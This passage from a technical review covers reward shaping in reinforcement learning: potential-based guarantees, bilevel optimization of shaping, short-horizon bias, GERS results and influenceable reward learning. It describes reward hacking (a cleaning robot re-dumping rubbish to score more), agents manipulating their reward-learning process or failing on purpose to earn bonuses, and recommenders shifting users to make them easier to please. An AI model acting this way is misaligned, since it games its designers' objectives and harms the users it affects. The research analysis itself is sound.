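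The inferred reward depends only on the state and the action, so it contains the *average* potential of the next state under the old transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to a state with potential 10 half the time and otherwise to one with potential 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the inferred reward includes $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. If the optimizer raises the probability of reaching the first state to 0.9, this term should become 8.1, but it stays at 4.5. The shaping term is then no longer a potential difference in the new environment, so the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell doesn't cover it, even though the theorem holds for all transition probabilities.

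The same error enters the outer gradient. To predict how the agent will respond, the optimizer needs the agent's value function $V$, and the inferred reward gives it $V - \Phi$. The estimated effect of the environment parameters $\theta$ on the agent's action values is then off by

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t+1}\,\nabla_\theta \bar\Phi_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $\bar\Phi_\theta(s,a)$ is the average potential of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. This would vanish if $\theta$ did not affect the transitions.

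A spurious potential term that fits the agent's behaviour in one environment generally fails to fit it in the next, so the paper's optimizer combines the rewards it infers after each of its updates to the environment. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and the environments differ enough, only the true reward, up to a constant, fits the behaviour in all of them. In a two-state demonstration, the agent's true reward was zero and the best environment parameter was 0.5. An optimizer that relied on a single inferred reward settled on another value, while one that combined its estimates reached 0.5.

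In a simulated eight-zone building, gradients based on a single inference grew to the order of $10^7$, while those from the combined method were about 10. This comparison overstates the harm from potentials, because the combined method also discards poorly measured directions in the data, which alone keeps the gradients small.

The remedy requires the designer to know the right features and have a model or simulator of the environment, and the proof assumes that the agent responds optimally to every change. The transitions also need to vary, because optimizer updates that barely alter them give little information about which part of the inferred reward is only a potential.

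## Whether optimizing for true return can replace the guarantee

Fitting a potential to a shaping reward can show that the reward might do harm, but not whether it does harm in a particular task. Many designers skip the potential form and rely on the outer level to reject whatever does harm. Bahrpeyma counts six additive shaping methods that choose their shaping by measured return, and none of them preserves the optimal policies exactly. The case for relying on measured return makes four assumptions:

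1. The outer level scores true return, and the task reward expresses what the designer wants.
2. Training during the search resembles the training that the agent gets in use.
3. The search finds a good shaping reward.
4. The tasks and the learner stay the same afterwards.

If all four conditions hold and the search includes the option of no shaping, the chosen shaping reward does at least as well as no shaping. A shaping reward that makes the agent ride in circles earns a low true return, so the search rejects it and the designer doesn't need a theorem to rule it out.

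### When the task reward is wrong

True return measures task reward, even when that reward is flawed. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how designers usually write a simple task reward, watch the agent find an unintended way to score well, and then add requirements.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward of 1 for each piece of rubbish it picks up. It can clear the floor for a return of 10, or get a return of 50 by repeatedly emptying its bin and picking the rubbish up again. Potential-based shaping preserves this difference of 40. An outer level that scores policies by true return also gives the second policy a higher score, and may add a shaping reward for emptying the bin if that helps the robot learn the policy.

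Neither approach repairs the task reward, and both can make the problem worse by helping a weak learner find a fault it would otherwise have missed. The designer needs evidence from outside the task reward, such as a person checking the floor.

### Short searches and long training

An outer level that scores the agent after a few updates favours quick gains over larger, slower ones. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, called this *short-horizon bias* and studied it for learning rates. Designers keep the stretch of ordinary training before each meta-update short because a meta-optimizer may need thousands of these updates.

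A problem with two parameters shows the effect. Let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}x^2 + 0.005y^2$, and start with $x = 1$ and $y = 20$. The gradient for $y$ is exact, while the gradient for $x$ is noisy, as if the best value of $x$ jumped around zero with variance 1. The expected losses for two step sizes are:

| Step size | Start | After 1 step | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 2.41 | 1.37 |
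| 1 | 2.50 | 2.46 | 0.54 |

The small step size performs better at first because it averages out the noise in $x$. After 200 steps it performs much worse, because $y$ has moved less than a fifth of the way to its best value.

Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 parameters for 250 steps. The final loss was 63.86 when they chose the learning rate and momentum greedily at each step, and 4.25 when they optimized the schedule for the final loss. They also trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was over a thousand times as high with a schedule chosen for its results at 100 steps as with one chosen for its results at 20,000.

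In Wu and colleagues' quadratic problem, the bias disappears if the gradients have no noise, or if all directions have the same curvature and noise. Policy gradients rarely meet either condition. Removing the noise only from the look-ahead doesn't work. When they evaluated each look-ahead on a single batch of data, the learning rates grew so large that training became unstable.

In a basic policy-gradient method, doubling every reward doubles the update, so a shaper that can scale the total reward also controls the step size. BARFI's shaper can scale the total reward because it weights the task reward. Many agents normalize their rewards or updates, which weakens this effect.

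Exploration causes a similar problem even with normalized updates. Suppose shaping toward an easy goal brings a return of 1 within two updates, while shaping toward a harder goal brings nothing for 20 updates and 10 from then on. An outer level with a horizon of five updates compares 1 with 0 and selects the easy goal. Later revisions repeat the same comparison, so revising more often doesn't help.

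A shaper that changes the objective can also pass a short search, because an agent may learn the harmful behaviour only later, as in the weighted loop between A and B.

According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), most methods meant for long training runs still use short look-aheads, scoring only one or a few inner updates. Differentiating through a whole run takes too much memory, and the gradients can vanish or explode.

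*Evolution strategies* avoid the memory problem by comparing the results of random changes to the outer parameters, so they can score an agent's whole lifetime without storing its updates. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) used them to learn an update rule for agents that takes the length of training into account. At every training length shown, agents with this rule ended with higher returns than agents with LPG, an earlier learned rule.

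Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, found that learned optimizers, small networks that compute another network's parameter updates, still have this bias. If every practice run starts from scratch, the optimizer sees the early steps far more often than the late ones. They therefore saved the state with the lowest loss in each run and resumed some later runs from there. Doing this often gave larger and noisier meta-gradients, which could make training collapse, so they first had the optimizer imitate a standard one.

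After less than seven GPU-hours of meta-training on tiny image tasks, one optimizer outperformed two well-tuned standard optimizers, AdamW and Muon, in training language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. Muon still did better on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Better meta-training can therefore greatly reduce the bias, although this work did not involve reward shaping.

### What the outer search finds

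The convergence theorem in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* guarantees at most that the outer gradient becomes small. Because the outer objective is not convex, the gradient can also be small at a poor local optimum or on a plateau. The theorem also assumes that, near every reward the search visits, the agent's solution is isolated and changes smoothly with the reward. Without that assumption, a small change in the reward could make the solution jump.

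In the A–B example, the fully trained agent leaves A if the weight in B is above about 0.58 and loops forever if it is below. The true return therefore jumps from 0 to 20 at that threshold and has zero gradient on either side. A search that starts at a weight of 0.2 gets no signal to raise it. This plateau differs from the flat objective for potentials, where every choice gives the same final return.

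At the threshold, looping and leaving are both optimal under the shaped reward, although their true returns are 0 and 20. Zeng and colleagues point out that the bilevel problem is not well defined here without a rule for choosing between the optimal policies. In practice, the agent may not follow that rule.

Many solvers give the agent a bonus for randomness, which smooths the step but may not help much. With a bonus weight of 1 and a shaping weight of 0.2, the best policy has about a 2 in 100 million chance of leaving A. The derivative of its true return with respect to the shaping weight is about 0.0001. A solver that stops when the squared gradient is below one in a million would stop at this shaping weight, although a weight of 1 would give a true return of almost 20.

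Training the agent for less time could restore the signal, because a partly trained agent still leaves A often enough to show that leaving gives a higher return. But shorter training brings back short-horizon bias.

If the outer level compares training runs, differences between random seeds can also hide the effect of the shaping, as Bahrpeyma notes. The shaper with the highest score may owe part of that score to luck. Among 60 equally good shapers with normally distributed errors in their scores, the top score exceeds the true value by 2.3 standard deviations of the error on average. The designer can correct this overestimate by retraining with the chosen shaper on new seeds, but the search may already have rejected a better one.

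### Scoring on other environments

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* presents GERS, a method for simulated robots that will face physical conditions they did not train in. The designer sees the agent's full experience in the training environment but only a total score from each validation environment used to judge the shaping. This could happen if a client lets a developer test an agent on a private system without sharing the records.

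The agent trains on the task reward plus a weighted sum of its normalized observations and actions:

$$\hat r_\nu(s,a) = R(s,a) + \nu^\top\phi(s,a)$$

The shaping term isn't a potential difference, and each weight in $\nu$ can range from −5 to 5. The evolution strategy CMA-ES proposes 60 sets of weights per generation. PPO trains one agent with each set for 81,920 steps, and all the agents start from the same policy. Each agent's score is its average task reward in 25 validation environments, with four episodes in each. CMA-ES uses the ranking of these scores to propose new weights, and the best agent's policy becomes the starting point for the next generation.

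The training environment has standard physics. In the validation environments, the body's mass and either gravity or floor friction range from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. The final test uses 100 new environments from the same range. One baseline is plain PPO in the training environment. The other is domain randomization, which trains directly on all 26 training and validation environments. The table shows average returns over five trials, with standard deviations:

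| Task | PPO | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS had a higher average than plain PPO on all four tasks, but no difference was significant after correction for eight comparisons. None could have been, because with five trials per method the smallest p-value a two-sided rank test can give is 2/252, or 0.0079, and the corrected threshold was 0.00625. GERS reached 0.0079 against PPO on the pendulum and Hopper, where its worst trial beat PPO's best, so the evidence for a difference on those two tasks is stronger than "insignificant" suggests.

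The cause of the gain is less clear. GERS repeatedly picks the best of 60 policies by their validation scores, which could improve generalization even if the reward never changed. The paper acknowledges this and calls for a comparison with an unmodified reward. The outer search in GERS did not converge, probably because 81,920 steps were too few to rank the candidates reliably. Longer training might improve the ranking but could also overfit the policies to the training environment.

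A full search of 100 generations uses about 490 million training steps, after 30 million steps of initial training, while domain randomization used 50 million. The search also runs 600,000 validation episodes, so it makes sense only when those episodes are easy to run and their trajectories are unavailable.

The validation environments widen the range of conditions for which the score is informative, but that range is still limited. On most tasks, the policies still did well when one of the two physical parameters exceeded three times its normal value. Performance dropped sharply when both did.

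GERS also does not test whether its final reward could train a new agent. That reward was used for only 81,920 steps, starting from a policy already trained on earlier rewards. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs the final policy, but it leaves little evidence about whether the reward can be reused. Zheng and colleagues successfully trained new agents with a learned reward in small grid worlds. A potential may not suit a new agent either, but it does not change which policies are optimal.

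### When the agent can influence the shaper

If a shaper learns from the agent's data, the agent's behaviour affects the rewards it later receives. Armstrong and colleagues analyse the related case of an agent that maximizes a reward function while still learning it. They call the learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy changes which reward function it can expect to learn. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent only discovers them.

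In their example, an agent on a grid can collect money or a stethoscope. The money is worth 10 if the agent's correct career is banking, and the stethoscope is worth 1 if the correct career is medicine. Each step costs 0.1. The agent can ask a parent which career is correct, and until it asks, it averages the two reward functions. When both parents would say "doctor", the trained agent never asks. It takes the money, for a total of 4.9 under its averaged reward and −0.1 under the correct one.

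Keeping the expected reward function fixed is not enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the flip, the agent can swap the reward functions for white and black. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is not riggable, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

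For a shaper, this problem arises only if the agent both influences the data and is trained to value the rewards that come after the shaper's next change. Suppose success in an episode earns 1, and the shaper adds a bonus of 3 for a success that follows a failure, to encourage struggling agents. An agent that maximizes each episode's return separately succeeds twice. But failing and then succeeding earns 4, while succeeding twice earns 2, so an agent that maximizes the total over two episodes fails the first one, which lowers its true return from 2 to 1.

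Most shaping methods in the literature train the agent on one episode at a time and treat the current reward as given, so they do not give the agent this incentive. The incentive can arise in a task without episodes, or when an agent is trained to maximize its return over its whole lifetime.

A correctly paired potential removes the agent's incentive to manipulate it within an episode, because the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi_0(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, even if its actions change the potential. Over several episodes, however, each new episode contributes minus the current potential of its start state, so the agent could gain by lowering that potential. Fixing the potential of every start state at zero prevents this.

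Armstrong and colleagues propose another remedy, using the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. One could approximate this by training the shaper only on data from a separate agent whose policy never changes. But the shaper would then no longer adapt to the learner, and that adaptation is much of the reason for training it.

Even if the agent is short-sighted, the outer level may favor behavior whose benefits come later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a program that predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. If the program cannot influence the numbers, its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent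 does not teach the program to do this because it reduces only the present error. When Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that copied the parameters of the best programs over those of the worst, the programs often learned to make the first number predictable in this way.

GERS also copies the winning policy, but its simulator resets each episode, so there is no lasting change to exploit. In a recommender system trained on real users, changes to the users can last, so the outer level might select a shaping reward that makes them easier to please, even though no single update of the recommender optimizes for that. A shaper that sets only the reward has less control over the outcome than an outer loop that also copies parameters.

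Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated recommender system.

### What each approach promises

Despite these problems, a reward outside the potential form is sometimes the better choice. A limited learner, such as the bird with the faulty model, can earn far more with such a reward, and BARFI did well even with a misleading hint.

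GERS gives another reason to use shaping rewards that are not potential-based. When the training environment differs from the one that matters, a designer may want the shaping to change which policy is best in training.

| | Potential-based shaping | Shaping chosen by true return |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The ranking of policies by task reward stays the same | The chosen shaper had the best measured return among those tried |
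| Policies covered | Every policy | The policies that training produced during the search |
| Amount of training | Final performance matches the task optimum only if the agent learns an optimal policy | The amount used in the search |
| Environments covered | Any, if the terminal and time-pairing conditions hold | Those used for scoring, and others like them |

Suppose the best possible true return is 100. After a million steps, an agent trained with a potential earns 60, and one trained with an unrestricted learned reward earns 80. A designer who stops there should use the learned reward. With ten million more steps, the first agent could approach 100. The second might stay at 80 because the policy that maximizes its learned reward has a true return of 80, or it might fall to zero as the looping agent does. The designer can't tell from the scores at a million steps which of these will happen.

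A designer who relies on measured return can test for this by freezing the shaper, training new agents with it on new seeds for at least as long as agents will train in use, and comparing them with unshaped agents. This addresses the risk that the shaper was selected by luck or judged on training runs that were too short. It does not address a faulty task reward or an environment that differs from the one tested.

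The two approaches can also be combined. According to Bahrpeyma, the theory allows an outer level to choose shaping by measured return while keeping it in potential form. Seoung and Lee's controller for the nuclear plant simulator comes close to this, but it does not set the terminal potential to zero.

A designer can also phase out the outside guidance. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Behboudian and colleagues that leaves the reward unchanged and lets advice influence the agent's choice of actions. The weight on the advice falls to zero, and under the method's conditions the agent converges to an optimal policy even if the advice is misleading. An outer level could optimize the advice for early performance, as long as it could not stop the weight from reaching zero.
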